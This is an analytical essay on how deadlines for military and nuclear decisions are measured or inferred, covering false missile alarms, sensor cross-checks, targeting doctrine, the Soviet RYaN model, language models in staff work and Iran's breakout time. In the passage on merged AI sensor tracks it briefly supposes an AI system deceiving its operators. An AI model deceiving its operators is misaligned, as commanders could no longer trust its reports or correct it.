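In January 1995, a Russian radar crew in the Murmansk region detected a large rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the crew. On their screens the rocket resembled a submarine-launched American Trident missile, on a path that would suit a single high-altitude explosion meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that would let him authorise a nuclear response. Commonplace Facts (2015), a trivia blog, says that the Russians had ten minutes to decide, and that the radar operators took eight to conclude that the rocket's path did not threaten Russia. Those figures are widely repeated, but given the source they are only a rough guide. It is clearer that the alarm ended because the radar kept tracking the rocket until its path ruled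 out an attack.

In March 1980, real missiles on a harmless path set off an American alarm. The Soviet Union had fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Warning officers look at a "threat fan", the area where a missile might land given the sensor measurements so far. One missile's fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from the site were not unusual, but this fan led NORAD and the Pentagon's command post to convene a threat assessment conference.

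Such errors are hard to avoid while the engine is still burning, because the missile is not yet on its final path. Waiting narrows the range of possible paths, but it also shortens the decision window.

### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

*Dual phenomenology* is the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Chambers and colleagues write that a reported attack on the United States must be confirmed this way before the system treats it as a viable threat. Hart and Goldwater's description of the American sensors of 1980 shows how it works.

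| Sensor | What it measures | When it reports | Who received its data directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat from a burning rocket motor | Shortly after launch | All four main command posts |
| PAVE PAWS radars on the coasts | Radio waves reflected from an object | Within minutes of a submarine launch | All four main command posts |
| Northern early-warning radars | Radio waves reflected from an object | Several minutes later, for land-based missiles | NORAD only |
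| A further radar, PARCS | Radio waves reflected from an object | Near the end of a land-based missile's flight | NORAD only |

A satellite first compares a hot spot with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. If the hot spot resembles one, duty officers at the command posts confer, then wait to see whether radar finds a solid object where a missile from that launch point should be. On Blair's timeline, radar confirms a land-based missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Analysts also ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation.

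Most faults cause a false warning from either infrared sensors or radar, but not both. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of an attack. An infrared satellite watching for launches would have reported nothing, because there was no rocket plume to detect.

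The benefit depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives one convincing ten-minute false alarm a year. Independent alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the radar, both will report a false attack about once a century. Shared faults then account for nearly all of the risk of a simultaneous false alarm, however good each sensor is.

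The 1979 scenario and the 1980 chip both introduced false data at NORAD, after the sensors' data had been combined. Other command posts had direct lines from the satellites and coastal radars, so they could see that those sensors were reporting no attack. This check would have been harder for land-based missiles in mid-flight, because only NORAD received the northern radars' data directly.

### How much the record proves

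Chambers and colleagues find that the system recognized every past false missile warning as false before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They base this on a 2017 review of nuclear close calls by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais. They judge a massive American launch without a real attack to be extremely unlikely, partly because the military has added safeguards since 1980. They also argue that even a president who received a mistaken report of an attack would rarely have good reason to launch. The Norwegian rocket fits their finding less well because Yeltsin had already opened the briefcase, though he gave no order.

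A newer danger is that a third party might hack into the warning system and inject false information. The result could resemble the events of 1979, when the display showed a realistic attack but the sensors detected nothing. To defeat the cross-check, an intruder would have to forge satellite and radar data that agreed with each other, or corrupt every display at a point after the two were combined.

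Critics accept most of these facts and still find the risk too high. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against launching missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) similarly worries that a future false alarm could come when people are ready to believe it. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, points out that there were other false alarms before and after the one in 1979.

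Serious false alarms have been too rare to show how reliably people catch them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers conferred 147 times about detections that might have threatened North America, but only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. All four were handled correctly, which would happen one time in sixteen even if the chance of failure were 50 percent each time. Counting all 147 as tests is much more reassuring, but most were probably easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a convincing false alarm during a war. The 1983 alarm is some evidence for optimism, because it was caught when relations were very bad, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. But it was caught partly because one officer distrusted his equipment, which can't be relied on to happen again.

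The critics have the stronger argument on one point. The checks work by waiting for more evidence, so their record in cases where people could wait is of little use in judging cases where people believe they can't.

### When there is no time for a second look

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew detected an aircraft approaching from Iran. They mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

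The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's recordings to show that the aircraft had been climbing, although some of the crew had reported it descending towards them. An operator had also associated it with a military identification signal that probably came from a different aircraft, still at the airport. The crew tried to check by sending warnings on civil and military distress frequencies, and the aircraft looked more suspicious when nobody answered. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, which left no time to send a pilot to look at the aircraft.

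The crew knew the aircraft's distance and speed, so they could easily calculate how long it would need to reach the ship. Their deadline was false because the airliner was not going to attack. Measuring its position more accurately would not have helped, but reading its altitude correctly might have.

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, so its operators believed they were under attack. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary found that they had about one minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive other units' picture of the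 airspace. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad.

According to the same summary, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the classification also determined how long the crew believed they could safely wait, and if it had been right, waiting might have killed them. Mistaking the aircraft for a missile therefore created both the false threat and the pressure to fire without checking it.

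### When one system draws the track

According to a Pacific Command history released through the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded to the 1980 alarms by forbidding commanders to move their forces or raise their readiness because of computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. SAC's duty officer was also told to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data straight from the sensors. Both instructions depend on someone still being able to see the sensor data separately.

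Suppose that a single AI system combines data from every satellite and radar and shows the commander one track with one arrival time. To produce that track, the system has to determine whether a hot spot detected by a satellite and a faint echo detected by a radar ten minutes later are the same object. It also has to discard detections that look like noise, estimate a path from the rest and classify whatever is on that path. Any of these steps can be wrong. Far simpler software made this kind of mistake in March 1980, when a radar computer matched a simulated target to a real one.

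A system that compares all the detections at once can find a weak signal that no single sensor would reveal, and it may reject many false alarms that would fool a person watching one screen. But merging the data can also remove the independence between sensors that makes dual phenomenology work. A satellite report of a launch may lead the system to classify a burst of radar noise as the missile's echo. The screen would then show two sensors in agreement, although the radar had detected no missile and the second "confirmation" had come from the satellite report.

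If the missile existed, the window would still be physically grounded, but the commander would have only a model's statement about the physics, not a measurement. The commander could not tell from the displayed time whether it came from a real missile, a software fault, an intruder's data or a system deceiving its operators.

Presentation tools for national leaders are also developing, though a better display does not necessarily mean that an AI system is merging the sensor data. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues noted that advisers would probably describe a fast-moving attack to the president by voice or video conference, and that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to support the decision. In 1980 SAC officers could telephone NORAD and find that their displays did not match. If every command post uses the same merged track, the displays will all match, and comparing them will give officers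 no reason to doubt the track.

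## How a system infers a deadline from intent or a passing opportunity

A system has to infer when an enemy will attack or a parked truck will drive away, because no sensor can measure these times. It usually does this in four steps. First, it collects *indicators*, which are observable signs that tend to come before the event. A model then uses them to estimate how likely the event is and when it would happen. The system compares this estimate with a threshold, the level of risk at which somebody has decided that waiting is no longer acceptable. Finally, it displays the time at which the estimate crosses the threshold.

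In a hypothetical version of the dawn warning, an adversary normally has a 1 percent chance of attacking within the next 24 hours. Satellite images now show its army setting up field hospitals. Analysts believe the army would do this before 80 percent of attacks, but also on 5 percent of days when no attack follows, so the hospitals are 16 times as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, the chance of attack rises from 1 percent to 14 percent. If the army's radios then fall silent, and analysts give that sign the same weight, the chance rises to 72 percent.

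The second jump assumes that the two signs are independent. If an exercise would explain both the hospitals and the radio silence, the silence adds almost no evidence and the chance stays near 14 percent. Sensors can also share a fault, but engineers can at least trace the wiring between them. The figures of 80 and 5 percent are also hard to check, because few countries have started enough wars for anyone to estimate such rates.

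The system must still turn the probability of an attack into a deadline. Suppose it cannot tell when in the 24 hours the attack would come, so it spreads the 72 percent evenly, at three percentage points an hour. A commander who accepts a 10 percent risk that the attack will come first has 3 hours and 20 minutes to act, while one who accepts 30 percent has 10 hours. If the system instead puts the chance of an attack at 14 percent, the commander who accepts 10 percent has about 17 hours, and the one who accepts 30 percent has no deadline because the risk never gets that high. All of these results are consistent with the same satellite images and radio silence.

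### A launcher that may drive away

When the deadline comes from a passing opportunity, the system tracks a chance that falls with time. Suppose a drone finds a mobile missile launcher parked by a road. The simplest model assumes that the launcher is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there. Its stays then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is still there after t minutes is

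*P(t) = exp(−t/m)*

where m is the mean stay. If a commander wants to strike only while this chance is at least p, the deadline is

*t = m · ln(1/p)*

| Mean stay | Deadline if the chance must be at least 20 percent | At least 50 percent | At least 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 97 min | 42 min | 13 min |
| 30 minutes | 48 min | 21 min | 7 min |

Halving the mean stay halves the deadline, and raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent cuts the deadline by about two thirds. The drone's camera can show that the launcher is there now, but it can't show the mean stay, which is an estimate, or the threshold, which is a preference.

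The estimate normally comes from earlier stays, which may be few. If ten launchers stayed for an average of 60 minutes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true mean runs from 35 to 125 minutes, so the deadline at the 50 percent threshold could be anywhere from 24 to 87 minutes. That range applies only if this crew behaves like the others, and a crew that has heard the drone may leave at once.

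The preference depends on what a strike would gain and lose. Suppose the losses, counting the munitions used and the danger to people nearby, are the same whether or not the launcher is still there. The strike is worth ordering only if the chance of hitting the launcher, multiplied by the benefit of destroying it, exceeds those losses. If the losses are half the benefit, the threshold is 50 percent, and if they are four fifths, it is 80 percent. A staff that worries more about civilians will therefore calculate a shorter deadline. After the 13 minutes, the strike is no longer worth the losses, so a commander who is still unsure should let the launcher go or look again. But on a screen they look just like 13 minutes until an attack, and officers may take them as a reason to hurry.

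If the drone still sees the launcher at minute 42, the exponential model estimates that it will stay another 42 minutes, because the model ignores how long it has already stayed. Unlike a missile's flight time, the deadline restarts with each sighting. A screen that kept counting down while the drone could still see the launcher would show less time remaining even though the model's estimate had not changed.

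Crews that follow a drill would need a different model. Suppose every stay lasts between 50 and 70 minutes, with any length in that range equally likely. The mean is still 60 minutes. If the drone saw the launcher arrive, the chance that it remains there is 100 percent for the first 50 minutes and falls to 80 percent at minute 54. If the drone found it already parked, at a random point in its stay, the chance falls to 80 percent just 12 minutes after the sighting. The 42-minute difference comes entirely from knowing when the launcher arrived, since the mean stay and the threshold are the same in both cases.

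### Time-sensitive targets in US doctrine

American officers had procedures for such targets long before AI systems could propose them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out how US forces choose and engage targets, calls the most urgent ones *time-sensitive targets*. A target can qualify because it endangers friendly forces or civilians, or soon will, or because it is valuable and will be exposed only briefly. Mobile ballistic missiles are the standard example, since planners usually know that they exist but not where they are.

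The commander also has to approve the target as important enough to justify reserving sensors and weapons for it or diverting them from other targets. An older official definition, quoted in U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting*, included only the danger and the fleeting opportunity. Under the 2018 wording, a truck that will be gone in ten minutes is not time-sensitive unless the commander has approved it as important enough.

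The doctrine calls the time a target is expected to stay in one place its *dwell time*, which corresponds to the mean stay in the launcher example. Staff engage an urgent target in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "fix" step they establish its position and identity, and make a "determination or estimation" of its window of vulnerability. This window governs how quickly they must act and which sensors and aircraft get priority. They update it while they track the target, and if they lose sight of the target they probably have to fix its position again. The procedure therefore already lets the deadline change with each new sighting. But it uses the same phrase for a window that staff have determined and one that they have only estimated, so a commander who hears only the number of minutes can't tell which it is.

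The preference comes from the commander's guidance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to state in advance how much risk they will accept, weighing the danger to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of leaving the target alone. A commander in a major war might accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly. In a limited operation, the same risk might call for slower, more detailed coordination.

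The more detailed procedures are not public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check any method it may contain for estimating dwell time.

### Launchers about to leave garrison

The deadline would be much harder to calculate in Chambers and colleagues' example, in which North Korea prepares to send its nuclear launchers out of garrison, than for the launcher by the road. A drone crew might have watched dozens of conventional launchers come and go, but nobody has watched North Korea disperse nuclear launchers in a war. A model would have to rely on exercises, other countries' practice, or what analysts think North Korean commanders would do. The formula would still produce a result even if m were a guess.

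North Korea might disperse its launchers to prepare for an attack or because it expected to be attacked, and at first the two might look the same. In both cases the American opportunity to strike the launchers in garrison would be closing. But in the second case the threat that made the opportunity seem urgent might not exist, and an American strike could start the nuclear war it was supposed to limit.

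Chambers and colleagues add that a window can close without the target moving. In a growing conventional war, Russia or China might start to damage the American systems that collect and pass on targeting information. American forces would then become less and less able to find and hit the launchers. A model of that window would have to predict how fast the enemy could damage those systems and how much the United States could repair.

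Scepticism about such windows has its own risks. Chambers and colleagues describe a scenario in which there are signs of further nuclear strikes, but the president has too little time to become confident in the assessment and doesn't act. The strikes then come, and the hesitation proves to be a grave error. Chambers and colleagues recommend better use of indicators before any launch, so that staff can start work on options sooner. This would help, but earlier signs usually have more innocent explanations, so a commander who wants more time has to accept weaker evidence.

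### The Soviet RYaN programme

The Soviet Union built a warning system of this kind. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. The National Security Archive (2018) has published his speeches. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It often appears in American documents as VRYAN, with the added V standing for "surprise".

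RYaN also had a computer model. Much of what is publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review, later partly declassified, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel advising the American president. The Board explains why Soviet leaders wanted earlier warning than radar could give. Until the early 1980s, their radars probably gave them about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes. In late 1983, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. (The Soviets credited the missile with a range of 2,500 km, but its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.) Signs of preparations for war might appear days or weeks before a launch.

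The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running by 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. At 60 the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike, and 70 would leave a comfortable margin. Below a critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

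One partly censored passage of the review adds that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40, but the source of this claim is censored. If the claim is right, RYaN included all four steps, from indicators to a time limit. Otherwise, the model still had a threshold, but crossing it triggered a warning without setting a time limit.

KGB analysts used the model to rate strength, but they assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively stronger. More data on Soviet labour or currency reserves could have made the model's rating of 45 more accurate without testing that assumption about American intentions. The Board thought the model might well have been right about Soviet weakness. American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads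 that their war plans required. A leader could accept that calculation and still see no reason to expect an attack.

Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to tell officers abroad what to collect for the operation, although it had asked for more time. Some officers thought that the short, arbitrary deadlines produced badly designed requirements. American agencies may also have accidentally supplied misleading indicators. The FBI noted that some double agents working for the United States had passed on material that could suggest plans for a first strike.

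### How much RYaN influenced Soviet leaders

In two estimates, in May and August 1984, US intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their public warnings were propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged these conclusions too certain. It pointed to secret speeches, shorter launch times for missile submarines, and the heightened alert of Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Board concluded that at least some Soviet leaders had feared an attack, though it called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

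*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, also finds genuine fear more likely than disinformation. In March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just putting out propaganda, and the National Security Archive thinks the answer was both. Much of the early evidence came from one man, the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky. The Soviet documents published in 2018 support his description of the operation and show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the Soviets rated an attack most likely between 1982 and 1984, but historians still disagree about how to read the archives and participants' memories.

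The evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is much stronger than the evidence that the computer caused their fear. The Politburo reportedly received the model's reports once a month. The Board suspected that leaders trained as engineers, as nearly all of them were, would find such a number persuasive. But it found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and said that its influence on the Politburo was unclear. Andropov launched the collection effort because he already believed that Washington was preparing for war, so RYaN may have been more a product of the fear than a cause of it. Still, a monthly score not far above the danger line is unlikely to have reassured them.

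The Board's main criticism of its own side was that the 1984 estimates had settled on a single explanation. It wanted analysts to give each serious possibility two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm if they wrongly rejected it. Propaganda might reasonably have looked like the most likely explanation in 1984, but wrongly dismissing a real Soviet fear of attack would have been far more dangerous than wrongly dismissing a propaganda campaign. The two weights correspond to the estimate and the preference in the launcher example, and showing a single time on a screen merges them.

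### When a language model states the time

The KGB's threshold was an explicit number, so an official with access could ask why it was 40 and not 30. A language model, which generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, can state a deadline that isn't based on any such number. Asked about the launcher, it might write that the vehicle will probably leave within 45 minutes. It may have copied the figure from an intelligence report, obtained it from a separate statistical program, or produced it because similar sentences tend to contain numbers like 45. The commander would read the same sentence in all three cases, but only the statistical program is sure to contain an explicit distribution of how long launchers stay in place.

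A model asked to explain its figure of 45 minutes can produce a mean stay and a threshold that give that result, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the figure arose. Staff could ask the same question 20 times to see how much the answers vary, but this would measure the stability of the model's answers rather than the variation in how long launchers stay.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report experiments at the US Army War College. Work with staff officers from US Army Northern Command showed that language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography, or reliably remember material that no longer fitted in their context window. Setting a deadline for a moving target may require all three abilities, since the system has to work out times and distances and keep track of when someone last saw the target.

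In a war game on 18 July 2025, one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models calculate much better than GPT-4o. But better arithmetic would not help much if nobody has recorded how long launchers usually stay in one place.

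In another exercise that month, students drafted American responses to a Chinese cyberattack and left out Taiwan. Donovan also left it out, apparently because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. This result shows that a system can miss an important consideration when its users have missed it too. If a staff forgot to mention an enemy exercise, the system might give them a deadline that did not account for it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly that generative AI cannot reason beyond the patterns in its data, but one exercise with one model is weak support for that claim.

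Little is publicly known about how military systems in service display time limits, or whether they show a margin of error. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) mentions that the Thunderforge project uses language models for planning across a theatre of war, but he does not describe its displays. He also writes that the Army's command systems have no effective way to show uncertainty in tactical situations. His prototype at the Army Cyber Institute is meant to simulate a small unit's plan and suggest better ones. He argues that its predictions should appear as a range of outcomes that depend on the enemy's route, intent and strength.

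Corbett's prototype uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. It gains 5 points for eliminating the enemy unit and loses 5 if its own squad is eliminated. Corbett also describes small penalties at each step, which encourage faster solutions. A preference for speed can therefore enter a system during training, before a commander sees a plan and without anyone setting a visible threshold. He has tested the prototype only on simulated squads of about ten soldiers, and a study with human users is still to come.

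The clearest published picture of an AI countdown is the invented scene that opens Wilcox and Metcalf's article. In it, a system detects a drone swarm over the Baltics, warns that the "decision window" is closing and gives an officer 60 seconds to authorise fire. The display shows 98.7 percent confidence in the threat assessment but no confidence figure for the 60-second deadline. A real display could easily do the same, and an officer might assume that the high confidence also applied to the deadline.

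## Deadlines that combine measurement and inference

Some decision windows combine measurement and inference. A planner might use a map and a known marching speed to calculate how soon enemy reinforcements could reach a bridge, but would have to infer whether the enemy means to send them. A commander who hears only "six hours" may trust the guess about the enemy's plans because the travel-time calculation is sound.

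The best-documented case is Iran's *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. Officials and analysts made the public claims about it. Nothing published suggests that an AI system set the deadlines, but one that combined the same evidence would need the same premises.

### How to calculate breakout time

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time depends on how much enrichment capacity a country has, how much uranium it can feed into its centrifuges, and how enriched that uranium already is.

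Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and T kilograms of leftovers, the work is

*S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x/(1 − x))*

The small letters p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, leftovers and feed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, published the figures needed for Iran two weeks before the strikes of June 2025. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that over 97 days at Fordow, an enrichment plant built into a mountain, up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges took in 560.3 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent and produced 166.6 kg enriched to 60 percent. About two thirds of the gas by weight is uranium.

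A common benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The second row below assumes that Iran would start with its uranium enriched to 60 percent and leave behind uranium enriched to 20 percent.

| | Feed | Product | Leftovers | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow's output in 97 days | 378 kg at 20% | 112 kg at 60% | 266 kg at about 3% | 556 units |
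| One bomb's worth | 48.6 kg at 60% | 27.8 kg at 90% | 20.8 kg at 20% | 62 units |

The bomb needs about a ninth of the work that these machines had just done, so they could have finished it in about 11 days. Fordow had up to 870 more IR-6 centrifuges, which were enriching natural uranium. With all 1,220 on the task the answer falls to about 3 days, plus however long Iran needed to rearrange them. (The 3 percent for the leftovers is itself calculated. If they were at 5 percent, the upper limit that the IAEA lists, the 11 days become 15.)

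The starting material matters most. The same 350 machines would have needed about two and a half years if they had started from natural uranium. Iran had already done nearly 99 percent of the enrichment work by the time it reached 60 percent enrichment.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of May 2025, "probably less than one week", is therefore plausible, and anyone with the inspection report can check it, but only for the machines that inspectors could see. The IAEA verified the uranium enriched to 60 percent as Iran detached each cylinder, relied on Iran's own estimates for some other material, and had been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacture since February 2021. It couldn't say how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

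Even the number of possible bombs depends on a convention. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 17 May. About 42 kg is in theory enough for one bomb (Fortune, 2025). Dividing the stockpile by 42 kg gives nearly ten bombs, the number in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025). Allowing for the leftovers in the table gives eight.

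### From uranium to a usable bomb

Breakout time ends with a container of gas. Someone still has to turn the gas into metal, machine the metal into a core, build explosives that compress the core evenly, and fit the whole device to a missile or another means of delivery. A leader who argues that Iran will soon have a bomb, and that an attack must therefore come now, needs at least these premises:

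| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Iran has enough 60 percent uranium | Measured until June 2025, inferred since |
| Its centrifuges could bring that uranium to 90 percent within a week or two | Calculated from measured output until June 2025, inferred since |
| Its leaders have decided to build a bomb, or soon will | Inferred |
| Its engineers could build a working warhead within months | Inferred |
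| They could deliver it | Inferred, with help from missile tests |
| An attack now would work better than a later attack or an agreement | Inferred |

Estimates of how long the warhead would take are few and loosely explained. When Iran and six other countries reached a nuclear agreement in 2015, US intelligence estimated one year. A State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service about the same figure in April 2022 and called it the "fastest reasonable path". In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress it would take "several months" but did not give his assumptions. IAEA reports indicated that Iran had neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system.

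The 2015 estimate assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and develop the warhead at the same time, so the time to a bomb was the longer of the two. Under the 2015 agreement, enrichment would have taken at least a year and the warhead a year, so a bomb was about a year away. By 2025 enrichment would have taken about a week, but a bomb would still have been a year away if the warhead took that long.

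The shorter breakout time also mattered because it gave other countries less time to notice the enrichment and stop it. According to Good Morning America, IAEA guidelines call for checking such highly enriched material every month, and a one-week breakout could begin and end between two checks.

### Who said what around the June 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. In an address that night, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, that it had recently taken unprecedented "steps to weaponize" it, and that it could have a weapon in a year or within a few months (*Operation Rising Lion*, 2025). The figure of nine bombs is close to the IAEA's data, but the speech offered no evidence of steps to weaponize. Netanyahu argued that leaders have to stop a danger before it has fully developed, that those who waited in the 1930s got a worse war, and that Iran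 was using negotiations to gain time. When the fighting ended on 24 June, he repeated the claim of urgency, saying that without the attack Israel "would have soon faced the danger of annihilation" (*Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, 2025).

US intelligence agencies agreed about the uranium but not about the decision to build a weapon. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, Gabbard (2025) told the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She also warned that Iran's uranium stockpile was at its highest level and that a long-standing Iranian taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding. President Trump said she was wrong, as ABC News noted a year later.

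On 10 June General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, testified that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week and enough for up to ten bombs in three weeks. The Washington Times (2025) found his testimony at odds with Gabbard's. Both could be right, because Kurilla was estimating what Iran could do "should the regime decide to sprint", while Gabbard was describing what its leaders had chosen.

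The IAEA called the growing stockpile a matter of "serious concern". Its director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that in June 2025 the agency had no information indicating a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon. A separate IAEA report from May 2025 described undeclared nuclear material and weapons-related activities at four sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). Iran maintained that it was enriching uranium only for reactor fuel.

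Critics sometimes underrate the case for attacking before a state decides to build a nuclear weapon. Enrichment at known plants is the easiest step for outsiders to watch and bomb, while engineers can design a warhead in ordinary buildings. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) had warned in March that weaponization was making steady progress "out of sight". A government that waits for proof of a decision may get it too late. However, IAEA and US officials had expressed confidence that they would detect a breakout, even at a secret plant.

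But this argument doesn't explain why the attack had to come in June 2025. In March 2022, a State Department official had already put breakout time at as little as one week. More than three years later it was still about a week, and Iran had not broken out. Breakout time is counted from when a country starts to break out, so it can stay at a week indefinitely. The new part of Netanyahu's account was the claim about weaponization, so the date depended mainly on the premise that outsiders could least easily check.

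Israel and the United States may also have seen an opportunity because Israeli air strikes the previous October had damaged Iran's air defences. *Statement from General Michael “Erik” Kurilla* (Kurilla, 2025) puts his testimony under the heading "A strategic window". Yet in a passage quoted by Iran International, Kurilla also expected Iran to remain "critically exposed" to Israeli attacks even if it rebuilt its defences, which implies that the opportunity would not close soon.

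The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* drew the opposite conclusion from the same inspection data, arguing that Trump had a "narrow window of opportunity" to negotiate limits on the programme. A larger stockpile makes both strikes and negotiations look urgent, and measuring it can't settle which to choose. The strikes did not settle that question either, since early assessments cited by Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, suggested that they might have set Iran back by only months.

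### "A week away" in 2026

The firmest premise in the table depended on the IAEA's inspections in Iran, which the agency stopped when the attacks began. It now estimates the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg and believes it is still in the country. But inspectors have not been able to check how much survives or how easily Iran could reach it.

The one-week figure was still in use on 21 February 2026, when Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said on Fox News that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, asked specialists whether this was right. Brendan Green of the University of Cincinnati found a week reasonable if Iran had both the uranium and the centrifuges, but he didn't know whether it had either. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute thought the number was probably based on the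 centrifuges Iran used to operate. He knew of none still running, though he was fairly sure Iran had some hidden. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association expected months, not a week. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had no access to its material, no machines to enrich it and no weapons programme to use it.

Witkoff had repeated the result of an old calculation after its inputs had changed. Trump, meanwhile, had given Iran ten days from 19 February to reach an agreement. That deadline was his choice and did not depend on how fast Iran could enrich uranium, but anyone who heard both numbers in the same week could easily have connected them.

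The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Four days later, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if they "didn't hit within two weeks" (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). Witkoff had spoken only of material, not a weapon. Even by Milley's estimate, building the warhead would have taken several more months. Trump may have believed what he said, in which case he made an error rather than manufacturing a deadline.

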